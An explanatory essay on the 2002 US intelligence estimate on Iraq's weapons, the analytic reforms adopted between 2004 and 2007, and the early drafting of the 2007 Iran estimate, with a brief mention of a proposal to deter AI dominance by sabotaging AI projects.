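# The 2007 US intelligence estimate on Iran, the reforms that followed the Iraq error, and what they can do to prevent mistaken attacks, including on AI projects

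## Preventive attack and the Iraq intelligence error of 2002

A preventive attack is an attack, or an act of sabotage, meant to stop a threat that may arise later. A preemptive attack strikes first at an enemy who is about to attack. The American-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003 was preventive, because the US government feared what Iraq might one day do with weapons it was supposedly building. US intelligence agencies had endorsed the belief that Iraq was building them in a joint estimate of October 2002, but a long search after the invasion found no active weapons programmes or significant stockpiles. The agencies then changed their rules for judging evidence. The most prominent product of the new rules was a 2007 estimate, which judged that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons work in 2003. Attacks on Iran followed in 2025 and 2026, and a 2025 proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, would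 have states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects behind them. In all these cases, it matters how far rules for weighing evidence can keep a state from attacking a threat that does not exist.

### Acting on a forecast

Prevention and preemption differ mostly in how far off the threat is, which affects the evidence available. A government considering a preemptive attack can look for massed troops or fuelled missiles, but one considering a preventive attack has to forecast the other state's capability (what it could build and how soon) and intention (whether it plans to build it). The government may judge that a threat exists when it does not (a false alarm) or that none exists when one does (a missed threat).

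Robert Jervis, a Columbia University political scientist whom the CIA hired to help it understand its mistakes on Iraq, firmly classed the war as preventive. In *The mother of all post-mortems*, Jervis (2017) argued that American and British leaders feared a long-term danger, and that invading clearly raised the immediate risks. In his view, they believed in the danger but misled the public about when it would arrive.

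*What Caused the Iraq War?* (Debs and Monteiro 2013), by two Yale political scientists, presents a model that shows why preventive war depends so heavily on intelligence. The model treats the pursuit of nuclear weapons as a costly investment that produces weapons only after a delay, during which a stronger rival can attack. If the rival could see every such investment, its threat to attack would be credible, so the weaker state would never start and there would be no war. But because real observers miss things, the weaker state may be tempted to build in secret, and the stronger one, unable to tell, may attack a state that has built nothing. War becomes more likely as information gets worse and as the feared shift in power grows relative to the losses expected from attacking. Debs and Monteiro use this comparison to explain why the United States invaded Iraq but did not attack North Korea,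 which did have a nuclear weapons programme. North Korea's conventional forces could have inflicted heavy losses on the United States and its allies.

Dual-use technology, which has both civil and military uses, makes intentions especially hard to judge. Enrichment raises the share of fissile uranium, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, and the same machines can make reactor fuel or, with much more enrichment, material for a bomb. In a small example from Iraq, the agencies' *Key Judgments* (2002) and the excerpts released with them reported that the country held about two and a half tons of uranium oxide enriched to 2.5 per cent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) permitted this stock and inspected it once a year. The same material could have been used to produce enough highly enriched uranium for about two weapons, and starting from it would have cut the number of enrichment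 machines Iraq initially needed by about half. Inspectors could weigh the oxide without learning what Iraq wanted it for.

### What an estimate is

A National Intelligence Estimate is the US intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint written judgment on a question. The National Intelligence Council leads the drafting. The *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) gives the fullest public account of how the process works and how it failed on Iraq. Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb chaired the presidential commission that wrote it, which examined intelligence about weapons of mass destruction and is usually called the WMD commission.

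As the commission explained in its Iraq chapter, *Case Study*, the council first sets the exact question. Its national intelligence officer for that subject then oversees the research and drafting. The agencies comment on the draft and send representatives to meetings where they argue over it. An agency that cannot accept a judgment may write a dissent. Outside readers review the text, and a board of senior officials approves it. This normally takes several months. The estimate opens with its key judgments, a short list of the main conclusions, and many busy readers read only those.

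Analysts express two kinds of uncertainty in such a document. Likelihood is how probable they think a statement is, and confidence is how good they think the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment are. In October 2002 the agencies judged with moderate confidence that Iraq was "likely" to have a nuclear weapon by 2007 to 2009. They thought an Iraqi weapon by then was probable, but they considered their evidence and reasoning only fair. The commission found that readers did not understand the confidence terms well and that the agencies had not explained them.

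Senators asked for the Iraq estimate in September 2002, during a debate about military action, and the agencies had three weeks to write it. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, they had never before written an estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. One long meeting replaced the usual rounds of argument, and the agencies' joint committee on nuclear matters never met to discuss the most contested evidence. The commission did not blame the rush, because most of the errors were older than the estimate and the drafters themselves thought that more time would probably not have changed their overall judgments.

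### The aluminium tubes

In early 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted them as rotors for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Most agencies came to agree, and in the estimate they called the purchases "compelling evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme.

The Department of Energy, where the government kept most of its nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were for artillery rockets. The commission's *Case Study* shows that it had good grounds. Iraq had declared an 81-millimetre rocket to international inspectors in 1996, and the rocket's body had the same alloy, dimensions and wall thickness as the tubes. The Energy Department had circulated those dimensions in August 2001. Yet the two main rocket analysts at the National Ground Intelligence Center, the Army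 office whose expertise the CIA relied on, told the commission that they had not known them. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the CIA rejected the idea in early September 2002 on the ground that it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

The tubes would also have made poor centrifuges. A government laboratory at Oak Ridge found that enriching uranium with them was possible but inefficient, and that producing a bomb a year would take 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges. Iraq was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, and the Energy Department pointed out that no country seeking a first bomb had ever run centrifuges on such a scale. The drafters also took a price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign that the tubes were a high priority for Iraq, though an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for tubes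 made to looser tolerances.

The centrifuge theory survived because of how analysts treated contrary facts. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, they dismissed it as a cover story. The commission remarked that the theory had become impossible to disprove, since both confirming and contradicting facts counted in its favour. The Iraq Survey Group, the search team sent in after the war, concluded that rockets best explained the tubes, though this left some details unexplained. For instance, Iraq had accepted lower-quality home-made tubes for its rockets while still shopping abroad for better ones.

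The estimate included the dissents. The State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that the evidence was inadequate to show that Iraq was rebuilding a nuclear weapons programme, and it thought the tubes were probably for rockets. The Energy Department also rejected the tubes as evidence, but it accepted the conclusion because of other purchases and reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. Those reports rested largely on documents about a sale by Niger, which the IAEA recognized as forgeries as soon as it examined them. One document gave the wrong day of the week for a date. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency would not have reached the conclusion without the tubes. So the agencies that the estimate called "most agencies" disagreed about which evidence supported their shared conclusion.

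### Curveball

The agencies relied on one man for their intelligence on biological weapons, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. He told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq made biological agents in mobile facilities. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense Intelligence Agency passed on almost 100 reports from him. Its human intelligence branch did not try to check whether he was telling the truth, because it saw its job as passing reports on and left the checking to analysts. The foreign service refused the CIA's requests to question him until the spring of 2004.

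There were early warnings about Curveball. An American official who met him in May 2000 found him hung over and speaking excellent English, although the foreign intelligence service had said he spoke none. In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Satellite pictures showed a wall across the path that his trailers supposedly used, but analysts speculated that Iraq had put it up temporarily to fool them. The analysts trusted him because his reports were detailed and technically plausible, and because, as the commission put it, his tales fitted what they already believed.

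Readers of the estimate could not have guessed any of this. The estimate cited multiple sources for the mobile facilities, who were Curveball and three others with one report each. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already issued a notice declaring one of those three a fabricator, but it had failed to withdraw his report, which stayed in circulation.

In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims before the UN Security Council. The head of the CIA division that dealt with the foreign intelligence service told the commission that he had warned the agency's deputy director, John McLaughlin, shortly before the speech. McLaughlin remembered no such warning, and the commission did not try to settle who was right. According to the commission, some officials between them and Powell knew of Curveball's flaws but not how much depended on him, while others knew how much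 depended on him but denied knowing of the flaws. The CIA's weapons analysts knew both and did not tell Powell. The agency withdrew Curveball's reporting in May 2004, after travel records had shown that he was not in Iraq when he claimed to have been at a weapons site.

### Old assumptions and lost caveats

The agencies misjudged the tubes and Curveball partly because they had missed a real threat before. In November 1990 they had judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War of 1991 they discovered a far larger programme than any intelligence service had suspected, and they resolved not to be fooled again. When UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998, the agencies lost most of their hard information. *Issues for the US Intelligence Community* (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), a review of the failure by former senior intelligence officers for the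 CIA, found that the analysis relied heavily on material from before the inspectors left and on long-held, untested assumptions. As late as December 2000 the agencies had seen no major step towards reviving the nuclear programme.

It was reasonable to suspect that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, was hiding something. The WMD commission criticized analysts for letting this hypothesis harden into a presumption and beginning to demand proof that Iraq did *not* have the weapons. Analysts then counted failed searches as evidence that the weapons were well hidden. One CIA memorandum presented years of fruitless UN searches for mobile laboratories as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well.

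The agencies also based assumptions on other assumptions, a fault the commission called layering. They put Iraq's chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 metric tons, largely because of Iraq's capacity to produce more and gaps in its old accounts. They added that Iraq had made much of it in the past year, because satellite pictures showed more activity at ammunition depots. But the United States had more than doubled its imagery collection against suspected Iraqi weapons sites from 2001 through 2002, and the analysts did not know the extent of the change. Much of the apparent increase in activity may have come from taking more pictures. One senior analyst said that the chemical weapons team had been moving towards the view that Iraq had little left, until Curveball's reports of biological weapons reversed this. The team reasoned that if Iraq was hiding biological weapons, it was probably hiding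 chemical ones too.

The estimate included some of the agencies' doubts, but not prominently, and the public version expressed fewer of them. The agencies admitted in the estimate that they knew even less about Iraq's nuclear programme than before the Gulf War, but only on page 13, after two statements that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. In May 2002, months before anyone requested the estimate, the White House had asked the National Intelligence Council for an unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons. The two texts were prepared in parallel, and when officials tried to make them consistent, they dropped phrases such as "we assess" from the public paper. The classified text begins "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, while the public paper, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), begins "Iraq has continued". The public could compare the two only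 after the White House released excerpts of the classified text in July 2003. The Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks the words that the public had not seen.

### The two inquiries, and Jervis's objection

The Senate Intelligence Committee reported first, in July 2004. According to PBS NewsHour's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004), its central finding was that the estimate's judgments "either overstated or were not supported by the underlying intelligence reporting", and it mainly blamed failures of analytic craft. *Senators Find Fault With Pre-war Iraq Intelligence* (2004) quotes the committee's vice chairman, Senator Rockefeller, who attributed the error to the agencies' initial presumption that Iraq had the weapons, which they never questioned. The committee added that nobody had used the existing procedures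 for challenging such assumptions.

The WMD commission agreed in March 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong", and it blamed a wider range of failures. The agencies had collected almost no useful intelligence, had badly analysed what they did have, and had not told policymakers how much of their assessment was assumption. The commission conceded that an estimate openly based on Iraq's past conduct would still have been wrong, but called it "far more defensible", because readers could have seen what they were relying on.

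Jervis took that concession further in his book *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), where he argued that the real failure was the estimate's certainty. The Wall Street Journal's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, a review of the book, reports his conclusion that even hard questioning would probably not have led the agencies to revise their analysis substantially, since their reading of Saddam was much more plausible than the alternatives. Better work would have produced the same answer with less certainty. Jervis later added that if the weapons had turned up, few people would have noticed that the agencies had been overconfident or had left their assumptions unexamined.

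His argument is persuasive on chemical and biological weapons but weaker on nuclear weapons. Iraq had owned chemical and biological weapons and lied about them, and, as Kerr and colleagues observed, no collection effort can convincingly show that a secretive regime has no programme. But what the tubes were suited for was a technical question that analysts could have answered, and the commission thought that an even-handed look should have pointed to rockets. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency could not have reached their nuclear conclusion without the tubes, so a correct answer should have moved them close to the State Department's view that the evidence was inadequate. That would have changed the key judgment on the weapon that mattered most. It would not have ruled out an Iraqi nuclear programme, though, and a president worried about small chances of catastrophe might have attacked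 anyway.

### Whether the estimate caused the war

People who argue about the estimate's role are often disputing both whether leaders distorted it and whether it influenced their decisions.

The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any judgment, and all the analysts it questioned denied that it had. Jervis, who says he initially suspected pressure, explained why he changed his mind in a 2010 exchange in the New York Review of Books. As far as anyone could tell, he argued, intelligence services in countries that opposed the war had reached similar conclusions. The American agencies most exposed to pressure were among the dissenters, and most of the judgments predated the pressure. The CIA also refused to tie Saddam to al-Qaeda, although the White House badly wanted it to. The writer Thomas Powers replied that Germany had warned the CIA about Curveball, that France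 denied having seen evidence of a secret weapons programme, and that the agency had simply given the president what he wanted. He granted that it had not done so on every point, and the al-Qaeda case is hard to reconcile with his account.

Analysts can still be influenced without being given orders. The commission heard from CIA weapons analysts that their managers rewarded judgments that fitted the consensus. An Energy Department analyst denied any political pressure but conceded that, before the war, the department had not wanted to say that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. Jervis himself allows for "politicization late in the day". He thinks that by the end of 2002 intelligence officers saw that war was coming whatever they said and stopped doing serious, unbiased work.

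The timing suggests that the estimate did not persuade the leaders to go to war. The White House had commissioned its public paper in May, and senators, not the president, asked for the estimate. The post *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, on an academic blog, relays claims that neither President Bush nor his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, read the whole estimate at the time, and that the public campaign for war had begun before the agencies wrote it. According to Powers, the estimate only had to remain credible long enough to persuade Congress to authorize a war that the president already wanted.

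Others give intelligence more weight. Debs and Monteiro argue that uncertainty about Iraq's nuclear programme was a real cause of the war and underpinned a broad consensus in Washington. Kerr and colleagues found that policymakers deferred to the agencies on weapons, where secret information and technical analysis seemed to give the agencies unique expertise. The same policymakers paid little attention to the agencies' largely correct assessments of what Iraq would be like after Saddam. They may have been deferring to experts on weapons, or favouring conclusions that supported their case. On this evidence, the estimate probably did more to win support for the war in Congress and the public debate than to create the desire for it.

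The WMD commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence they received, and its 74 recommendations were for the intelligence agencies. The rules that officials adopted between 2004 and 2007 also governed how analysts write and did not cover presidents' decisions.

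## The rules adopted between 2004 and 2007

In December 2004, before the WMD commission had finished its work, Congress passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, which created the post of Director of National Intelligence to oversee the US intelligence agencies. Three sections of the act concern the quality of analysis. They leave most of the detail to the Director, who supplied it in written orders called Intelligence Community Directives. The National Intelligence Council, now part of the Director's office, changed its procedures for estimates over the same period.

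The commission's March 2005 report listed faults for the new Director to correct. In its chapter on *Analysis*, the commission wrote that analysts should tell policymakers what they know, what they don't know, what they think, and why. It found that analysts had difficulty stating their assumptions, explaining their logic and admitting what they did not know. Official reviews had reported similar problems for decades, and the commission blamed the lack of progress on institutional resistance, secrecy and a lack of political will. It wanted common standards for all 15 intelligence organizations, so that analysts in different organizations could understand and rely on each other's work. It also wanted each organization to keep its own analysts, because it valued their competing views. These aims are compatible as long as the standards govern how analysts show their reasoning and not what they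 conclude.

### What the 2004 Act requires

Section 1017 covers alternative analysis, which means deliberately developing and testing explanations other than the favoured one. It gave the Director 180 days to set up a process and make a person or office responsible for ensuring that the agencies do this "as appropriate". The agencies already had procedures for challenging assumptions in 2002, but the Senate committee found that nobody had used them on Iraq. Section 1017 makes someone answerable for such omissions, though "as appropriate" leaves room to decide that a particular product does not need a challenge.

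Under section 1019 the Director must also appoint someone to check the quality of finished intelligence from every agency. This inspector may oversee analysis in general but may not help to produce any particular product, so nobody inspects their own work. Each year the inspector chooses subjects and examines in detail what the agencies have written about them, to establish whether analysts used all available sources, described how reliable those sources were, expressed their uncertainty properly, separated intelligence from their own assumptions, and included alternative analysis where appropriate. An inspector applying these criteria would have found much to criticize in the Iraq estimate, which attributed the mobile biological facilities to multiple sources when the case depended mostly on Curveball.

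The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) reports on its archived web page *Objectivity* that it evaluates hundreds of finished products and interviews senior readers. Because policymakers have already received the products by then, these reviews can improve the next estimate but come too late to correct a mistaken one before a leader acts on it.

Section 1020 requires the Director to name a person in the office to whom its analysts can bring complaints. That person can counsel them, arbitrate disputes and open inquiries into poor analysis, bias or politicization. Section 1019, as in force in December 2025, also requires an annual survey of intelligence staff about objectivity.

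### Directive 203

Mike McConnell, then Director of National Intelligence, issued Intelligence Community Directive 203 on 21 June 2007. In a passage quoted by the Federation of American Scientists in *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX*, the directive required analysts and managers not to distort their assessments to support a particular policy, political viewpoint or audience. It also required analysts to state their confidence in each judgment, explain the basis for it, and note gaps and significant contrary reporting.

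James Clapper, a later Director, replaced this text in January 2015. The revision, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It also requires analysts to follow nine standards of tradecraft, the profession's word for sound working methods. The directive does not mention Iraq. The right-hand column below lists, for each tradecraft standard, an error from 2002 that it could have prevented or exposed.

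| Standard | What analysts must do | Matching error on Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Describe the quality and credibility of sources | Readers could not see how much depended on Curveball |
| Uncertainty | Express likelihood and confidence, and explain the causes of doubt | The agencies left their confidence terms unexplained and admitted how little they knew only on page 13 |
| Assumptions | Separate information from assumptions and judgments | Analysts built assumptions about chemical weapons on other assumptions |
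| Alternatives | Assess plausible rival explanations | Analysts never seriously tested the idea that Iraq had no active programmes |
| Relevance | Address what the analysis implies for its readers | No close match |
| Logic | Reason coherently and acknowledge contrary information | Analysts treated failed searches as evidence of good hiding |
| Change | Explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones | Curveball's biological reports reversed a shift towards doubt about chemical weapons |
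| Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgment possible and express it clearly | The public paper lost phrases such as "we assess" |
| Visuals | Use charts, maps and images where they help | No close match |

The standard on assumptions could have made the most difference to the nuclear judgment. Under this standard, analysts should state any assumption their argument depends on and explain what would follow if it were wrong. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose nuclear conclusion relied on the aluminium tubes, would have had to write something like "if the tubes are for rockets, we would no longer reach this conclusion". Members of Congress who read that sentence would have seen how much the conclusion depended on a technical dispute in which the government's own nuclear experts thought the CIA was wrong.

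Under the standard on accuracy, analysts must not avoid a hard judgment to reduce the risk of being wrong. An agency that had just raised a false alarm might otherwise become too cautious, write vague assessments and miss a real threat. The agencies' failure to spot Iraq's programme before 1991 had led to the opposite error, making them too ready to see one in 2002.

Clapper's successors have changed the directive only slightly. One amendment made the official who hears analysts' complaints more independent. Another requires agencies to train analysts in the standards every year, whereas the original 2015 text called only for training programmes to cover them properly.

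### Likelihood and confidence

The 2015 revision ties words for likelihood to percentages. Analysts must choose terms from one of two sets, and if they mix the sets, they must explain that the terms express the same assessment of probability.

| Usual term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
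| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale stops short of 0 and 100 per cent, so no term on it expresses certainty. "Likely" covers a wide range, and threats that analysts correctly call likely will turn out not to exist between a fifth and nearly half of the time. A leader who treats "likely" as certain would order many mistaken attacks even if the analysts made no errors.

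Confidence is separate from likelihood. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and seen about 500 heads can put the chance of heads at 50 per cent with high confidence, and another ten tosses will hardly change that figure. Someone who has never tossed the coin and suspects it is weighted may also guess 50 per cent, but ten tosses could change that guess a lot. For a government considering a preventive attack, low confidence is a reason to look for more evidence before acting, if the threat is distant enough to allow it.

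The National Intelligence Council began defining its terms in a box in every estimate. *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013), a study of the 2007 Iran estimate, reprints the box. High confidence generally means that the information is good or that the question allows a solid answer, though the judgment may still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced but not well enough corroborated. Low confidence means that the information is questionable or fragmentary, or that analysts have serious concerns about the sources. A judgment that depended on Curveball would have been rated low confidence if the people who knew his history had rated it.

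These definitions did not end the confusion. Like the Iraq estimate, the Iran estimate of November 2007 mixed likelihood and confidence in a single sentence. The agencies assessed "with low confidence" that Iran "probably" had imported some material usable in a weapon, meaning that this was more likely than not but the evidence was poor. A hurried reader could easily conclude that they thought it unlikely.

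A National Intelligence University paper (NIU 2024), written by the government for its own analysts and later released, traces the agencies' attempts to clarify their statements of confidence. The 2007 version of Directive 203 required these statements without defining confidence, and agencies adopted different criteria. All of them stressed the quality of the sources, while some also weighed the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. Senior readers complained, and in 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director, ordered analysts to state likelihood and confidence separately in estimates and in the president's daily briefing. The 2015 revision of the directive extended this to all the agencies by forbidding analysts to combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in one sentence.

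NIU doubts that likelihood and confidence are as separate as the rule implies. Its example is an analyst who writes that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow, then expresses low confidence in that judgment. This makes no sense, because an analyst with poor evidence has no grounds for a probability as high as 95 per cent. The objection is sound, but it mostly applies to the ends of the scale. A judgment of "likely" can rest on strong or weak evidence, and a leader deciding whether to attack would want to know which. NIU's practical complaint, that analysts seem to choose "moderate" for most products, is more damaging, since readers learn very little from a label that hardly varies.

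### Checking sources and drafts

The council also changed how it vets sources. Under procedures it described in the 2007 estimates, the heads of the main collecting agencies must submit formal assessments of the strengths, weaknesses and overall credibility of the sources behind an estimate's critical judgments. The requirement applies to the services that run spies, intercept communications and take satellite pictures, and to the Defense Intelligence Agency and the State Department's intelligence bureau. The CIA-based National Clandestine Service also checks the draft for sources that an agency has recalled or seriously questioned.

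That last check should have caught the fabricator whose report stayed in circulation and helped to support Curveball's story. For Curveball, the Defense Intelligence Agency would have had to give its own assessment of a man whose truthfulness it had never tried to check. An agency may judge its own sources too leniently, and the foreign service that controlled Curveball would still have refused access to him. But an honest entry of "unverified" would have warned readers.

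McConnell issued a companion order on sourcing, Directive 206, in October 2007. It required "consistent and structured sourcing information" for all the significant reporting on which judgments and confidence levels depend, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues Directives on History, Sourcing, Priorities*. Under a later revision, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, analysts add a numbered endnote whenever a judgment depends on a source. The note should lead to the most original version of the information, so that one report repeated in several documents does not look like several reports. Analysts also describe anything that affects a source's credibility, such as its access, motives, age or possible deception. ODNI strongly encourages, but does not require, a summary of which sources matter most and where they agree or conflict. In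 the Iraq estimate, such a summary would have exposed the thin sourcing on mobile facilities.

Only readers with access to the classified text see the sourcing, because agencies remove it before they release a product to the public. In a crisis, agencies may also send out a product without full sourcing and add it within 30 days. A government rushing towards an attack could therefore receive the analysis before the notes that would help it judge the evidence.

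Estimates had long included dissents, but the council began to explain the reasons for a disagreement and display them prominently in the key judgments. In 2002 this would have shown readers at the outset that the "most agencies" behind the nuclear conclusion disagreed about the tubes.

Dissents can supply only views that some agency holds. *Intelligence Estimates* (Best, 2007), a Congressional Research Service report, pointed out that nobody in the agencies was known to have judged that Iraq had only minimal weapons capabilities. The Iraq estimate therefore contained no argument that Saddam was bluffing. Best recalled that Joseph Nye, a former chairman of the National Intelligence Council, had wanted drafters to ask what it would take for their estimate to be dramatically wrong. Alternative analysis is meant to answer that question by requiring someone to develop the missing explanation,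 whether or not any agency believes it.

The council also added a check before publication. Treverton reports that Thomas Fingar, who chaired the council and oversaw analysis for the Director, had his Analytic Integrity and Standards Staff independently review the draft of the Iran estimate before the agency heads met to approve it. Independent readers of the Iraq estimate could have asked why the dimensions of Iraq's declared rocket did not settle the dispute over the tubes. Unlike the inspections under section 1019, a review at this stage can change an estimate before leaders read it.

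The ombuds hears complaints in confidence and is a check on pressure from politicians or from managers, such as those at the CIA who had rewarded agreement with the consensus on Iraq. Section 1020 covers only analysts in the Director's own office, but Directive 203 lets analysts elsewhere go to the ombuds after trying their own agency's procedures, or immediately if they think those procedures would expose them. In 2015 the ombuds also headed the group responsible for analytic standards, but the later amendment made the role a senior post whose holder can have no other job in the office. The ombuds can advise, arbitrate and investigate, but the directive does not let them withdraw a product.

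### How alternative analysis works

Directive 203 requires analysts to consider alternatives but does not prescribe a technique. Intelligence agencies commonly teach a check of key assumptions, devil's advocacy, and the analysis of competing hypotheses.

In a key assumptions check, analysts write down their main judgment and then list everything that must be true for it to hold, including things so obvious that nobody has mentioned them. For each item they ask why they believe it, whether it was truer in the past than it is now, and what would show it to be false. They keep the assumptions the judgment depends on and mark those with weak support. On Iraq, analysts inferred from satellite pictures that activity at ammunition depots had increased. This inference depended on the satellites photographing the depots about as often as before. If anyone had written that assumption down and asked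 the imagery specialists about it, they would have learned that the United States had more than doubled its coverage of suspected weapons sites.

A devil's advocate builds the strongest case against the favoured judgment. The advocate picks the assumptions that look most vulnerable, rechecks the original reports for gaps or deception, and presents the contrary case to the people who hold the main view. In 2002 an advocate could have argued that Iraq had destroyed its weapons and was hiding the fact, perhaps to deter its neighbours, and that years of fruitless searches were what one would expect if there was nothing to find. But everyone knows the advocate is playing a part, so colleagues can listen politely and change nothing.

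Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses to counter the habit of picking a favourite explanation and collecting support for it. Analysts list all the reasonable hypotheses and all the significant evidence, including the absence of things they would expect to see. They put both in a grid, then take one piece of evidence at a time and judge how well it fits each hypothesis. Evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well doesn't help them choose. The analysts then try to disprove the hypotheses and favour the one that the evidence counts against least. Finally, they check which few pieces of evidence the result depends on, report how likely the losing hypotheses remain, and list future observations that would change their minds.

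For the aluminium tubes, a grid filled in with facts from the WMD commission's report might look like this.

| Evidence | For centrifuges | For rockets |
|---|---|---|
| The tubes matched the alloy, dimensions and wall thickness of a rocket that Iraq had declared in 1996 | Poor fit, unless Iraq copied the rocket as a cover | Good fit |
| Iraq sought enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, though 10,000 to 14,000 could produce a bomb a year | Poor fit | Good fit |
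| Enriching uranium with the tubes was possible but inefficient | Rather poor fit | Good fit |
| Iraq would pay up to $17.50 a tube | Good fit | Good fit |
| Iraq said the tubes were for rockets | Good fit, as a cover story | Good fit |
| Reports claimed that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa | Good fit | Good fit, since Iraq could have done both |
| Iraq shopped abroad while accepting lower-quality home-made tubes for its rockets | Good fit | Rather poor fit |

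The price, Iraq's own explanation and the reports about Africa can be set aside because they do not help distinguish between the hypotheses. The remaining evidence favours rockets, though one point is unexplained. This result depends most on the match with the declared rocket, so the obvious next step was to confirm the rocket's specifications. A CIA officer had proposed much the same thing, but the agency rejected the suggestion.

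Invented numbers can show why the match matters. Suppose an analyst begins by thinking centrifuges four times as likely as rockets, and that so exact a match is ten times as likely if the tubes are for rockets. The odds then become 10 to 4 in favour of rockets, or about 71 per cent, so the analyst should now think rockets more likely. But if the analyst assumes that Iraq would certainly have copied a rocket as a cover, the match is about equally likely under both hypotheses and the odds stay the same. Most CIA analysts reasoned in roughly this way. The grid cannot prevent such reasoning, but it requires analysts to write down the assumption of a cover, so colleagues can ask what evidence they have for it.

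The technique also depends on analysts having the facts. The grid would have been far less decisive without the declared rocket's dimensions, which the Army's main rocket analysts said they had not known. The grid also covers only the question analysts use it to examine, so it can suggest what the tubes were for but cannot settle whether Iraq had a nuclear programme.

### Whom the rules bind

These rules impose duties only on the Director, the heads of agencies and their staff. Nothing in the three sections of the Act or the two directives requires a president to ask for an estimate before ordering an attack, to read one, to wait for one or to explain a decision that contradicts it. ODNI states on its objectivity page that the agencies make no policy recommendations. Best noted that presidents sometimes decide within a small circle of advisers for fear of leaks, and that some policymakers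 trust their own experience and contacts over the views of senior intelligence officials. The rules can help a leader who wants to know whether a threat is real, but they do not stop one who has already decided to attack from ignoring the estimate.

A president can also replace the officials who apply the rules. In June 2026 the acting Director removed roughly 50 career and political staff in less than a week, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup*. Palmer (2026) reported in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* that by October a new Director, Jay Clayton, was undoing the work of his last two predecessors. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that intelligence staff are learning from firings and lost security clearances to keep quiet to protect their jobs. If Curlee is right, dissents and complaints to the ombuds could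 stop working as safeguards even if Directive 203 stays the same, because both depend on somebody speaking up.

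## How the 2007 Iran estimate was made and what it said

In May 2005, two months after the WMD commission called them "dead wrong" about Iraq, US intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons, though they did not consider Iran immovable. They judged with moderate confidence that it was unlikely to have a weapon before the early to mid-2010s. The National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), the public part of the estimate that replaced these judgments, prints the old and new versions side by side.

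The agencies had grounds for suspicion. In August 2002 an Iranian dissident group revealed two secret nuclear sites, including an enrichment plant at Natanz. By November 2004 the IAEA had listed so many breaches of Iran's obligations that it wrote of a "pattern of concealment". But Treverton recounts that a year earlier it had reported "no evidence" that the hidden work was linked to a weapons programme. In October 2003 Iran had also agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment.

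The journalist Gareth Porter argues that the 2001 and 2005 estimates made the same error as the Iraq estimate, because they reversed the burden of proof and concluded without hard evidence that Iran had a covert weapons programme. The agencies' 2007 findings support only part of his complaint, since the agencies were still highly confident that Iran had been working on nuclear weapons until 2003. If they were right, the mistake in 2005 was to describe the work as ongoing when it had stopped about a year and a half earlier.

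### A draft that repeated 2005

According to Treverton, the National Intelligence Council decided in late 2006 to write a new estimate. Iran had resumed enrichment that January, and some of the information behind the old judgment was several years old. Thomas Fingar, the council's chairman, also thought the new procedures were working well enough for an estimate that was sure to attract scrutiny. Other accounts put the start earlier, and Iran Nuclear Watch's *New National Intelligence Estimate on Iran Underway* (2006) described the work as already in progress in early October.

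Members of Congress wanted an estimate because they feared another war based on bad intelligence. In the spring of 2006 Senate Democrats wrote to President Bush asking him to order one, to "avoid repeating mistakes made in the run-up to the conflict in Iraq" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Democrats Seek Iran Intelligence Estimate*). That autumn Congress made it a legal requirement. Section 1213 of the defence authorization act for 2007 gave the Director of National Intelligence 90 days to submit a comprehensive estimate on Iran. It also required the Director to supply an unclassified summary, as far as the protection of sources allowed, and the president to report on his objectives and strategy on Iran. The National Intelligence Council planned three estimates instead of one to make the task manageable.

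The 90 days ran out in early 2007 before the estimate was finished. In January, John Negroponte, then the Director, was still telling the Senate that Iran was determined to build nuclear weapons, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (2007). Fingar received a nearly final draft in early June and found its judgments essentially the same as those from 2005, though somewhat clearer. The draft then needed only the agency heads' approval.

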